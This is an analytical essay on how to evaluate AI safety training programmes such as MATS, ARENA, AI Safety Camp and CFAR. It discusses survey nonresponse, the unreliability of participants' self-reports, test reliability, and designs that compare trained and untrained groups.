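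ML4Good was more careful in its 2026 impact assessment, which tried to extrapolate to people who hadn't answered. Any such extrapolation has to estimate the missing answers from other people's answers. Keys used those of late respondents. An evaluator can also use those of respondents with similar backgrounds, giving more weight to groups that answered less often. If a third of the students replied but half of the engineers did, each student's answer would count for more. This works if the students who replied are like those who didn't, which nobody knows. Reporting the worst-case bounds alongside the extrapolation lets readers see how much the result depends on that assumption.

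ML4Good also asks bootcamp applicants to commit to completing surveys afterwards, though they don't sign anything formal. This is an easy way to raise the response rate, because people promise before they know whether they will enjoy the bootcamp or find a job.

### Looking people up

An evaluator can avoid much of the problem for career outcomes by looking people up, as Animal Advocacy Careers did on LinkedIn. Personal websites and organisations' staff pages can fill some of the gaps. MATS said in 2024 that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public.

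A search for outcomes has to start from everyone who took part, rather than from the people who succeeded. AI Safety Camp, whose part-time online programme puts newcomers into small teams to work on a research project, counts 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 organisations founded by its alumni. It says the jobs listed "are just the positions we know about". The list probably leaves out some successes, but it also leaves out everyone who attended and went on to do something else, so evaluators can't calculate a placement rate from it.

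Ryan Kidd of MATS has suggested building a database of everyone who works in AI safety and how they got there, which would show which programmes they had attended. But a programme could appear often just because it admits a lot of people, and the database would miss people who attended a programme and then left the field. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to be included. It could contain people who never found work in the field, but they may be the least interested in being included.

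Public records also have gaps. A software engineer with an up-to-date LinkedIn page is easy to classify, but a PhD student or an independent researcher may be doing AI safety work that no job title shows. If staff count everyone they can't find as outside the field, the true placement rate is at least as high as the one they report, provided they classify everyone else correctly. When comparing two groups, staff have to search equally hard for both. If they know the fellows personally, they will find more of the fellows' jobs than of the rejected applicants', which makes the fellowship look better.

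### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research, a research consultancy that AI Safety Camp commissioned to assess its programme, traced people in this way. The assessors looked at what 101 participants had been doing before and after the camp, and added evidence from a survey. To find people who had entered the field because of the camp, they looked for a sudden increase in involvement in AI safety after it. But they warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so someone whose involvement increased may not have needed the camp.

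In the end they judged that 5% to 10% of the 101 participants, or about five to ten people, had plausibly become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. They put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. If the lower cost goes with the higher percentage, spending was about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant. Almost all the uncertainty about the cost per additional researcher therefore comes from judging how many would have joined the field anyway.

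Arb had no comparison group, but rejected applicants could have served as one. The camp received 405 applications for 32 projects in its tenth edition, so it turns many people away, and an evaluator could trace them in the same way.

BlueDot Impact made a similar judgement, but it also had a useful record of participants' career plans in 2022. It compared these plans with the participants' survey answers in 2024 and estimated that 20 people, about 6% of the cohort, were working on AI safety who would not have been without the course. This is within Arb's range for the camp, but the agreement proves little because both figures rest on judgements about individuals and the two programmes are quite different.

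AI Safety Camp's organisers had also hoped to learn whether meeting in person worked better than meeting online, and said the assessment would partly determine whether they restarted the in-person camps. The comparison is difficult because the camp moved online when the pandemic began, so alumni of the in-person camps have had longer to find jobs and entered a smaller field with fewer competing programmes.

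Arb disclosed a conflict of interest. AI Safety Camp paid for the assessment and lists Arb, which two camp alumni founded, among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising appeal, one of the organisers said that he had also worried about the conflict. He said that he and his co-organiser had told Arb they wanted neutral research, and that Gavin, of Arb, had deliberately stood back and put Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, in charge. He added that Misha, also of Arb, had attended early camps. He concluded that readers should read the report sceptically and look for unsound premises.

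An alumnus who had given the camp €5,000 agreed that an independently commissioned report would be better evidence, but wondered who would have commissioned one. He thought the assessment mostly consisted of asking alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now. He also doubted that it had caught everyone's achievements, because a grant that followed from his own project had been missing from the spreadsheets until he told the organisers. Missing successes would make the camp look worse, but corrections will mostly come from enthusiastic alumni like him and favour the programme, since people who left the field have little reason to check its spreadsheets.

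He defended the camp partly by pointing out that many people he met in AI safety had started there, including, he thought, four of the six people on his research team. But he was meeting only people who had stayed in the field. If 90 out of 100 participants had left, he would still have met the other ten, and they would probably have praised the camp. The other organiser faced the same problem when she weighed one participant who regretted joining against the alumni she regularly met who had found it useful.

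Critics also objected that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work. The same organiser agreed that this was important. She was less sure how well the camp's best alumni would have done without it, and had asked Arb to interview them for a second report. Those interviews could show how the camp helped particular people, but not how often it did, because Arb would have chosen the interviewees for their success.

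## How far participants' own reports can be trusted

In the interviews that AI Safety Camp wanted, Arb would have asked the camp's best alumni how it had helped them. Most evaluations in this field rely on answers to questions like this. Respondents can easily answer some of them honestly and correctly, but have no way of knowing the answers to others.

### Four kinds of question

In ARENA's survey on the last day of its September 2025 bootcamp, participants rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10, their skill in reinforcement learning at 5.8, and their agreement that the programme had left them better placed to work in technical AI safety at 8.7. They also estimated that they would have needed 10.8 weeks to learn the content on their own.

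A participant can rate her enjoyment by consulting her feelings, but to rate her skill she needs a standard to measure herself against. To say whether she is better placed than before, she also has to remember where she started and judge both points by the same standard. The 10.8 weeks is a counterfactual estimate, which is harder still because she has to imagine a period of self-study that never happened.

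Participants' own reports are the best evidence available for some outcomes, such as whether they are happier or less stuck after a workshop. But a test is better evidence of skill, and a comparison group is better evidence of what would have happened without the workshop.

Satisfaction ratings are the easiest results to report, but they are weak evidence of impact. Of ARENA's 27 participants, 21 rated their enjoyment at 9 or 10, and the two previous cohorts averaged 9.1 and 9.3. Organisers could spot a disaster from low scores, but they can't tell which cohort learned more from scores this high and this similar. Participants surveyed on the last day also haven't yet tried to use their new skills in a job. MATS left impact out of its retrospective on the summer 2023 programme because a fellow's research and career are hard to judge until 3 to 12 months afterwards.

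### When the workshop teaches the right answer

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. In a before-and-after study this does no harm if they exaggerate equally both times:

reported change = true change + (later exaggeration − earlier exaggeration)

Keys thought that CFAR's participants had reasons to exaggerate on both surveys. Before the workshop, they were describing themselves to the people who were about to teach them. A year later, they might have wanted to confirm their belief that the workshop had helped.

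Keys was more worried about questions where the workshop had changed people's idea of a good answer, such as how regularly they anticipate obstacles. The average answer to that question, on a scale from "almost never" to "almost always", rose by 0.48 standard deviations, the largest effect he reported for any single question. But someone who anticipates obstacles half the time might choose the middle of the scale before the workshop, then a higher answer after learning that good planners do this, even if her habits hadn't changed. Keys advised readers to put less weight on this result, and on the change in how far emotions help rather than hinder, than on similar changes elsewhere in the survey.

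Questions about particular events leave less room for vague, flattering answers. CFAR asked participants whether they could recall a specific time in the past week when they had discussed whether a bias had affected them. The share who said yes rose from 56% to 64%, which could be chance. There was no sign of an increase in conversations where a friend suggested an improvement or in those about strategies for being more effective. The three questions combined showed a change of 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.2. That rules out a rise as large as the one for obstacles, but not a modest one.

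At least one change also appeared when the questions were concrete. CFAR asked people how many hours they had worked the previous day, and for how many of those hours they had felt like doing the task at hand. The share of hours when they felt like it rose from 56% to 63%, which was statistically significant. The questions about conversations did not cover planning, so they can't show whether participants really anticipated more obstacles. CFAR could have tested this by asking people to list the obstacles they had considered before starting their latest project.

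### Asking friends

CFAR's main check on self-reports was to survey two friends of each participant, before the workshop and again about a year later. Friends haven't taken the classes, so they haven't learned which answers sound best. They can also notice changes the participant has missed, or see no sign of a change she is sure of. But they are poor judges of private matters, such as whether someone feels motivated at work, and a participant who comes home enthusiastic may persuade them that she has changed.

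CFAR sent friends the later survey only after the participant had completed their own, so it got no follow-up reports from friends about the 61 people who never answered. Friends might have been able to say how some of them were doing.

In December 2015 Keys had almost finished collecting the friends' answers and promised to report the results, but CFAR does not appear to have published them. The result for obstacles would be much more convincing if friends had also noticed better planning. If they hadn't, it would be hard to know whether the participants were wrong or the friends had not seen them plan.

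### Effort and loyalty

Someone who has taken five weeks off work for a bootcamp has a motive to conclude that it was worthwhile, because otherwise she has to admit that she wasted the time. Keys thought this was less of a problem for CFAR because he had asked participants how they were now, not how much they had improved. ARENA asked participants whether they were better placed, which encourages this kind of justification.

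Loyalty to the organisers can have a similar effect. Several ARENA participants praised the teaching assistants in their comments, one of them by name. A participant who is grateful to the staff and knows that funders may read the results might give a 9 when she would privately give a 7. Alumni who want the programme to survive could keep inflating their ratings for years.

An anonymous survey should reduce answers given out of loyalty, but it won't stop people from persuading themselves that their time was well spent. The organisers could randomly give half of the participants a named survey and the other half an anonymous one. The gap between the two averages would show roughly how much loyalty affects the answers. Anonymous respondents can choose a private code so that an evaluator can still match their earlier and later answers.

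The effect of effort on participants' reports is harder to test. A workshop that charges people different prices could check whether those who paid more report larger benefits, but they may also be richer or keener. Assigning discounts at random would solve that problem.

### A standard that moves

Training can change the standard by which people judge themselves. This effect, called response shift, can make a useful course look less effective than it was. Some ARENA participants said their ratings understated their progress, because they realised only during the course how little they had known at the start. A beginner who rates herself 4 out of 10 may deserve a 2 by the standard she holds five weeks later.

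ARENA attributed the problem to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. This effect may explain why a beginner's first rating is too high. Response shift occurs when the same person later applies a stricter standard.

ARENA's own figures fit this explanation. Participants rated their general skill in each subject and also their ability to do particular tasks.

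| Subject | General skill, before and after | Particular task | Ability at the task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 6.1 | Identifying circuits inside a model | 4.2 → 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 5.8 | Building a standard type of agent | 4.2 → 7.6 |
| Evaluating language models | 4.2 → 7.0 | Designing an evaluation | 5.2 → 8.7 |

ARENA participants' ratings of their general skill rose by 2.4 to 2.8 points, but their ratings of their ability at specific tasks rose by 3.4 to 3.7. One possible explanation is that participants learn during the course how much a subject like interpretability contains, so their ratings of their command of it rise more slowly, whereas a task like building an agent means much the same to them before and after. A simpler explanation is that ARENA taught these tasks directly, so participants improved more at them than at the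 subject as a whole. Both explanations are probably partly right.

The usual remedy is a retrospective pre-test. At the end of the course, the evaluator asks participants to rate their present skill and then, by the same standard, the skill they had at the start. Suppose a participant rated herself 4 before the course and 6 after it, but now says she started at 2. The ordinary comparison gives an improvement of 2 points, while the retrospective one gives 4.

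Participants who rate both their past and present ability after a course use the same standard for both ratings. But they have to rate their past ability from memory, and those who want to believe in the course can rate it too low. If this method gives a different result from ratings collected before and after the course, the evaluator can't tell from the ratings alone whether participants misjudged their ability at the start or exaggerated their improvement afterwards. It is best to use both methods and to give at least some participants a test.

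Participants' standards can also shift in a way that exaggerates their improvement. CFAR's participants reported finding helpful techniques more often after the workshop, but they may only have started counting small habits as techniques. In that case, they would probably also have reported hearing about techniques more often, and they didn't. They reported trying more of the techniques they heard about, and succeeding with 39% of those they tried, up from 31%. This is some evidence against a broader definition of "technique", although participants might also have become more generous about what counts as success.

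### How well people judge their own learning

Researchers have often compared self-ratings with tests. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) combined studies from education and workplace training. People's ratings of their own knowledge were most strongly related to their motivation and their satisfaction with the course, and only moderately to what they had learned. Even after practice at self-assessment with feedback, people's ratings did not fully match what they had learned. Sitzmann and colleagues recommended giving self-assessment a smaller role in evaluation.

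*A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers 67 studies and more than 68,500 people, found a correlation of 0.466 between language learners' self-ratings and their performance. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, choosing the better of two learners by their self-ratings would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. How closely ratings matched performance depended partly on the criteria learners received and whether they had been trained to assess themselves.

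But these correlations measure whether people who rate themselves highly also score highly, and to evaluate a programme we need to know whether people can judge its effect on themselves. If everyone overrated themselves by 2 points, the correlations would not change. They also don't show that when someone's rating rises, their skill has risen. Keys pointed out in CFAR's defence that the happiness scale he used agrees with how happy people's friends say they are. That is good evidence that the scale can distinguish happy people from unhappy ones, but weaker evidence that it can detect how much one person changed in a year.

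### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this, though with software rather than training. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers chose at random, for each task, whether AI tools were allowed.

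Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. After the study, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Their estimate after the study was therefore in the wrong direction and off by about 39 percentage points.

The developers were in a better position to judge than most programme participants are. Each had completed about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI and half without, whereas someone who attends a fellowship has not experienced the same year without it. The developers' estimate also moved only four points from their prediction. Alumni who say that a programme helped them may similarly be repeating what they expected when they applied.

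The developers themselves reported how long each task took, and the researchers compared the average times for tasks with and without AI. So the same people supplied the data behind the 19% slowdown and the mistaken belief in a 20% speed-up. Reporting how long a task took requires memory or a note of the time, whereas judging the effect of AI requires comparing work done with it to work done without it. Random assignment let the researchers make that comparison for the developers.

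The trial is strong evidence that sincere, experienced people can be badly wrong about an effect on themselves. It doesn't show how wrong fellowship alumni are, so it would be a mistake to subtract 39 points from every alumni survey. The trial included only 16 developers, and AI may make work feel easier without making it faster, which would mislead people in a way that a bootcamp might not.

The result also doesn't describe current AI tools. In a follow-up published in February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks developers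 probably worked faster with AI by early 2026. Since the true effect is unknown, the follow-up can't show whether developers have become better at judging how AI affects their speed.

### Small changes of wording

People's reports of their own gains can depend heavily on the question asked. In a survey from May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median respondent reported completing tasks three times as fast, but reported that the value of their work had risen only by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on which of three wordings METR used. Two of these wordings were meant to give equivalent answers but did not.

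METR expects speed to overstate value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. ARENA's 10.8 weeks may overstate the benefit of the bootcamp for the same reason. Without the bootcamp, a participant might have spent three weeks learning only the parts she needed for her next job. Her answer to ARENA's question could therefore be accurate without measuring how much time the bootcamp saved her.

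An earlier cohort gave a similar answer. In 2024, ARENA asked 33 participants how long they would need to learn the content with its materials but no teachers or partners, and the average was 10.2 weeks. This shows that the answers are stable, but they could still be wrong. In the trial of AI tools, both the developers and outside experts in economics and machine learning expected AI to save time, and both groups were wrong. ARENA could check the estimates by asking some of the people who study its materials alone to log their hours.

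METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR weakly suspects that its staff were more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected or done different work. A programme could tell its alumni that people often overestimate such effects before asking them for an estimate. This might make the answers more accurate or just teach alumni that a modest answer sounds better.

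### What MATS alumni say

The 78% figure from the MATS alumni survey published in 2024 combined publications that "possibly" depended on the fellowship with those that "probably" did. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance and "probably" means 75%, and that everyone else's publication would certainly have happened without MATS. Then about 20% of the publications would have depended on MATS if all of the 78% had answered "possibly", and about 59% if all had answered "probably". Reporting the two answers separately would have taken no extra effort, and asking respondents for a percentage would have been better still.

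Ryan Kidd of MATS has also quoted two founders. Marius Hobbhahn said that his organisation, Apollo Research, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland said that something like his research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Hoogland's answer is more useful to an evaluator because it describes what would have happened without MATS and estimates the delay.

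The later survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that the most common single answer was better research or technical skills, which 32 alumni mentioned, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24), a reference from their mentor (21) and individual support from staff (13). It concludes that connections and credentials matter most and that alumni name skills less often, but this holds only if one adds up the answers about CVs, connections and references. Their total is larger partly because the survey offered three such options and only one for skills.

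These are alumni's subjective views, a limitation noted in the analysis. An alumnus who got a reference from his mentor usually doesn't know whether it got him the job, but his employer might. METR similarly recommends asking managers about gains from AI, because they may be less biased than the people using it. An evaluator of a fellowship could ask alumni's later supervisors, who have less reason than the fellowship's mentors to think well of it.

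### Better questions

Evaluators can often improve a question by asking for something the respondent has seen or done.

| Common question | Better question |
|---|---|
| How regularly do you plan for obstacles? | What obstacles did you consider before starting your latest project? |
| How good are you at reinforcement learning? | Which of these tasks have you completed without help in the past month? |
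| How much has the programme changed your career plans? | What do you plan to be doing in eighteen months? (asked before and after) |
| Would you have published this without us? | Which of these would you most likely have done with those months instead? |

The concrete questions work less well for things people do rarely. A person who does something about once a month will usually answer "no" if asked about the past week, so the evaluator learns little about her habits. The evaluator needs to survey more people or ask about a longer period, which people remember less well. Short diaries on several randomly chosen days would help.

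Listing what participants might have done instead stops them from comparing the programme with doing nothing. MATS did this for its winter 2023–24 programme, and 24% of fellows said they might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor. The fellowship may have improved these fellows' research or kept them in the field, but evaluators can't credit it with all the alignment work they did that winter. Fellows could choose several options, so the percentages don't show what each person would most likely have done. Asking for a single choice, or for probabilities adding up to 100%, would fix that.

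Asking before the programme is better still, because nobody can then adjust their answer to fit what happened later. BlueDot did this when it recorded career plans in 2022. An application form could ask everyone to estimate the chance that they would be working full-time on AI safety in eighteen months if they were rejected. Applicants might skew their answers to look committed or in need of help, so the organisers should promise that reviewers won't see the answers.

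The rejected applicants' outcomes would then show how accurate such forecasts are. Suppose rejected applicants gave themselves, on average, a 50% chance of entering the field without the programme, and 40% entered it, so their forecasts were 10 points too high. If admitted applicants had given themselves a 60% chance, the best estimate is that about 50% would have entered anyway. If 75% of them did enter, the programme's effect was about 25 points, not the 15 that their own forecasts imply. This assumes that both groups were equally overconfident and that rejection itself discouraged nobody from entering.

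## Testing reasoning and research skill directly

An evaluator can test whether a programme taught participants to think better or do better research by setting them a task and marking it. Comparing applicants' forecasts with their later careers only shows how well they predicted. Marking a task avoids relying on participants' opinions of their own ability, but the evaluator has to show that the marks measure the skill in question.

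### What a test needs

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. Two people marking the same essay should give it similar marks, and someone who sits a test twice in a week should get similar scores. A measure is valid if it measures what the evaluator means it to measure. A vocabulary quiz might be very reliable and still be a poor test of whether someone can write.

Suppose each score is a person's true level plus random error. Reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. Random error spreads the scores out, so the same improvement looks smaller when expressed in standard deviations:

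measured d = true d × √ρ

To detect a true effect of 0.4 with 80% power, a trial needs 98 people per group if the test is perfectly reliable and 196 if ρ is 0.5. Longer tests are more reliable because the errors on different questions partly cancel out. If one question has a reliability of ρ, then for k similar questions:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A single question with a reliability of 0.2 is nearly useless, but by the Spearman-Brown formula, ten such questions together have a reliability of 0.71. The formula also applies to adding markers.

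Adding questions does not make a test more valid. A reader suggested that CFAR use Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of abstract puzzles. CFAR's researcher liked that it measures performance, but he could imagine someone becoming brilliant at solving practical problems while her score hardly changed.

A test also hides improvement if most people get nearly everything right before the course (a ceiling effect) or if it is too hard for almost everyone (a floor effect). People may also do better the second time because they remember the questions, which is called a practice effect. Finally, evaluators usually want to see transfer, which is improvement on tasks the course did not teach. Transfer is called near if those tasks resemble the lessons and far if they look quite different.

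### CFAR's interviews and bias tests

CFAR hoped that its 2012 interviews would measure epistemic rationality, or how well people form beliefs, but dropped them partly because the scoring was unreliable. The trial was so small that even with a perfect measure it could have detected only effects of about 1.0 standard deviation or more. A measure with a reliability of 0.5 would have raised that minimum to about 1.4.

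In the 2014–15 surveys, Keys instead used short questions to test calibration (whether people's confidence matches how often they are right), anchoring (the influence of a number one has just seen), framing (the influence of how a question is phrased) and disjunctive reasoning (working through several possibilities). To avoid practice effects, he gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half about a year later.

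This precaution greatly reduced statistical power. If n people answer a question twice and their answers correlate at r, the average change has a variance of 2(1 − r)/n, in squared standard deviations. If half of them answer before and the other half after, the difference has a variance of 4/n. The split design therefore needs 2/(1 − r) times as many people for the same power, or four times as many if r is 0.5.

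On calibration, anchoring and framing, Keys found no significant bias, either among those who answered before the workshop or in the whole sample. Keys concluded that the study was too small, so this result does not show that the participants were unbiased. A study that can't detect a bias is also unlikely to detect a reduction in it, because the reduction is much harder to detect. In a typical anchoring test, some people see a high number and others a low one, and the bias is the gap between their answers. The workshop's effect is the difference between two such gaps, each measured in half of the sample. Even if the workshop removed the bias completely, detecting this would take four times as many people as detecting the bias.

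The disjunctive question had a clearer result. Participants were told that Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and that Anne is looking at George, who is not married. They then had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. The share who got this right rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% after it, but the difference was not significant, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. To detect a rise of that size reliably, CFAR would have needed about 450 people to answer before the workshop and another 450 after it. The question had also appeared in the 2012 census of LessWrong readers, where 46% got it right, so some participants may already have known the answer.

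CFAR could have kept more statistical power by writing two versions of each question. Half the participants would answer version A before the workshop and version B afterwards, and the other half would do the reverse. Everyone would contribute to both surveys without seeing the same question twice, and any difference in difficulty between the versions would cancel out.

### Games and videos against bias

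Other researchers have found large effects on tests of bias. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments in which each participant either watched a video of about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. The video and the game both explained three biases and how to counter them, but the game also gave players practice and personal feedback. Participants took tests of bias before the training, straight after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later. City, University of London's *Video games improve decision making* gives the average reductions in bias.

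| Experiment | Training | Reduction straight after | Reduction 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bias blind spot, confirmation bias, misjudging the causes of behaviour | Game | 46% | 35% |
| | Video | 19% | 20% |
| 2: anchoring, judging by resemblance, assuming others think alike | Game | 32% | 24% |
| | Video | 25% | 19% |

Everyone received some training, so practice with the tests may explain part of each reduction. Practice can't easily explain why the game did better, because both groups took the tests equally often. After two or three months, the game's lead was 15 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 in the second. The extra half hour may explain some of that lead.

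The participants had probably learned more than the answers to particular problems, since they also improved on kinds of problem the training had not covered. However, they took the tests of bias after a lesson on bias. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has suggested that people can correct a bias when reminded of it, but will not correct it in ordinary life, where nothing reminds them.

### A test that students did not know was a test

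Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried to answer this doubt in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They offered the first of the two games to graduate business students at HEC Paris, who signed up for sessions spread over 20 days. In a separate course with different teachers, the students also had to solve a business case that was not on the syllabus. Only some had played the game by then.

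In the case, which was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The story favoured racing, but two graphs, read together, showed that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold. Of the 182 trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained ones. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, as first published, describes this as a 29% reduction, but 13.4 percentage points out of 72.2 is 19%. The abstract on the Association for Psychological Science's website gives the 19% figure.

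The students chose their own sessions, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The trained students scored higher on a three-question test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind, averaging 2.44 out of 3 compared with 2.18 for the others. The game may have caused this difference, or more reflective students may have signed up for earlier sessions. The effect on the decision remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades.

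They also compared students who had played the game in the few days before the case with those who played in the few days after, since which came first is largely a matter of luck. Among the 50 who played within a day of the case, half of the trained students chose to race, compared with 86% of the untrained ones. This makes selection a less likely explanation, but these trained students had only just played, so the result is weak evidence on whether the effect lasts. Of the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, which is 9 points below the full untrained group, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between recent and earlier players, but with so few early players, the effect could have faded a good deal without their test detecting it.

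It is also unclear what the students had learned. Two coders who did not know which students had been trained counted the arguments in each written answer. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They also did not make more use of the temperature, on which the right decision depended. They seem to have become less one-sided without getting better at finding the decisive evidence. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge that students may also have thought of their arguments only after deciding.

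Grades, admission-test scores and cognitive reflection did not predict who raced. Sellier and colleagues took this as evidence that the effect was not due to more able students. It also raises a question about the test's validity, because students who reason well should do better on a good test of reasoning. However, a single yes-or-no decision is a noisy measure, so the study may have missed a connection. Although the race was hypothetical, the study is still better evidence of changed behaviour than a questionnaire about bias.

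A longer course might have more lasting effects. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, report effects above 0.80 standard deviations at least 16 months after a college class ended. After that long, students were probably not just repeating a recent lesson, but a college class is very different from a four-day workshop.

### Forecasts that events can score

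A forecasting tournament gives people questions that nobody can yet answer, so they can't have memorised the answers. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, competed for four years in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Its members gave probabilities for political and economic events, and the organisers scored them once the outcomes were known. In its simplest form, the Brier score for one forecast is:

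Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared trained forecasters with a control group. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better (lower) over four years. If the control group averaged 0.20, the trained group would have averaged between about 0.18 and 0.19. This is a modest gain, but the training took less than an hour and the forecasters had to apply it to new questions long afterwards. Mellers et al. also found that training in probability improved both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

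These results are good evidence of skill at forecasting, which is what the training taught. They don't show that the forecasters made better decisions at work or at home. It is also unclear which part of the training helped, a question Chang and colleagues left to future research.

The tournament's main advantage over CFAR's tests was the number of answers it collected. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, or about 200 each, and found that the same people tended to do well over two years. With so many forecasts per person, a few lucky guesses matter much less than on a test with one question about each bias.

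### The same questions before or after a course

In *Training Minds, Shaping Policies*, Márquez and Scartascini (2026) studied a free online course in behavioural economics for public officials in Latin America and the Caribbean. Everyone could take the course, but the Inter-American Development Bank randomised when students took the test. One group answered seven questions before the course, and the other saw the questions only at the end. The second group scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the six questions that had an answer marked as correct.

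This design avoids practice effects because the main comparison uses each person's first attempt. It also helps with dropout. Only 202 of the 399 people who started the course finished it, but both groups took it, so the researchers could compare finishers with finishers, which is impossible in a trial that turns away its control group. The comparison assumes that taking the test at the start didn't affect who stayed.

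The results for individual questions are more informative than the total.

| Question | Correct before the course | Correct after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Count the triangles in a figure | 37% | 44%, not significant |
| All but 8 of 15 sheep die: how many are left? | 50% | 71% |
| Lilies double daily and fill a lake in 48 days: when is it half full? | 50% | 69% |
| Best way, by behavioural economics, to promote solar panels | 59% | 93% |
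| Most effective kind of bonus | 26% | 80% |
| Save 200 people for certain, or take a 40% chance of saving 1,000 | 55% | 45%, not significant |

About 70% of the total gain came from the questions on solar panels and bonuses, which are closest to the course material. On the bonus question, the answer the researchers counted as correct was to pay the bonus first and take it back if the work is poor, because people try harder to avoid a loss, an idea the course emphasised. A student who chose that answer had learned what the course taught but might not design a better bonus scheme.

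The sheep and lily puzzles are better evidence of transfer, because the course did not drill students in arithmetic puzzles. But it did teach them that quick, intuitive answers are often wrong, so they may have become more suspicious of trick questions in particular. The disease question required officials to compare averages in a policy decision, and those who had taken the course did no better, though preferring to save 200 people for certain isn't necessarily a mistake.

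Márquez and Scartascini checked whether students who had finished the early modules longer ago did worse, and found no sign of it. The average gap was only 12 days for the first module and 6 for the second, so the check can't show how much students remember after a year. They claim only an improvement within the training period, and they did not measure whether the officials designed better policies.

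A programme could easily copy this design without turning anyone away. ARENA, for example, could give half its participants a test on the first day and the other half the same test on the last day. A single cohort of 27 would be too small for most purposes, but several combined could show how much participants learn in five weeks.

### Tests for AI safety researchers

ARENA asks participants to rate their ability to design an evaluation of a language model. It could instead ask them to design one. Employers call this kind of task a work sample, and it is more obviously valid than a logic puzzle because it is part of the job. Participants might get four hours to plan an experiment that tests a claim about a model and to say which results would change their minds. If places were allocated by lottery, the applicants who lost could do the same task, which would give graders comparable work from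 both groups. Kidd's idea of having experts grade fellows' projects would not provide that comparison.

The markers should not know who attended the programme or when each person did the task. Sellier and colleagues' coders worked this way. Their combined counts of arguments for and against racing had reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.90, and their counts of neutral statements, which were harder to classify, had a reliability of 0.70. The quality of a research plan is even harder to judge. If one marker's scores have a reliability of 0.5, a trial would need about 126 people per group to detect a true effect of half a standard deviation. Averaging three markers' scores would reduce that to about 84.

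Markers may recognise alumni even with names removed, because alumni may use the programme's vocabulary or its favourite software. The evaluator can check this by asking markers to guess who attended. If they guess better than chance, she can give everyone taking the test the same template and code library. Before using the test, she should try it on some experienced researchers and newcomers. If the researchers don't do clearly better, the test probably isn't measuring research skill.

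Research plans rarely have a single right answer. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) suggests that, when nobody knows the truth, good judges can be recognised by whether they rate similar cases alike and different cases differently. An evaluator could ask participants to review a dozen short research proposals. Three would be versions of the same proposal: the original, a reworded copy, and a copy with a serious flaw added. A participant who rates the flawed copy as highly as the original has missed the flaw, even if her comments sound sensible.

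A replication task is easier to mark. The evaluator gives participants a paper's description of an experiment, asks them to reproduce its main result, and checks their numbers and code. This tests whether people can carry out an experiment properly, but not whether they can choose one worth doing. If the result is not yet public, participants can't find the answer online.

Forecasts could test a different part of research judgement. Before a group of mentors runs its next 40 experiments, participants could estimate the probability of each possible result, and the evaluator could score these estimates once the results are in. Rejected applicants could make the same forecasts in an afternoon. But a good forecaster may have few ideas of her own, so this test would work best alongside a work sample.

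### When participants can use AI

AI assistants make all of these tests harder to interpret. If participants work at home, the evaluator can't tell how much of a research plan is their own. An assistant that can solve most of the task also creates a ceiling effect, because weak and strong participants submit similar answers. The programme might then seem to have taught nothing because the test couldn't detect what participants learned.

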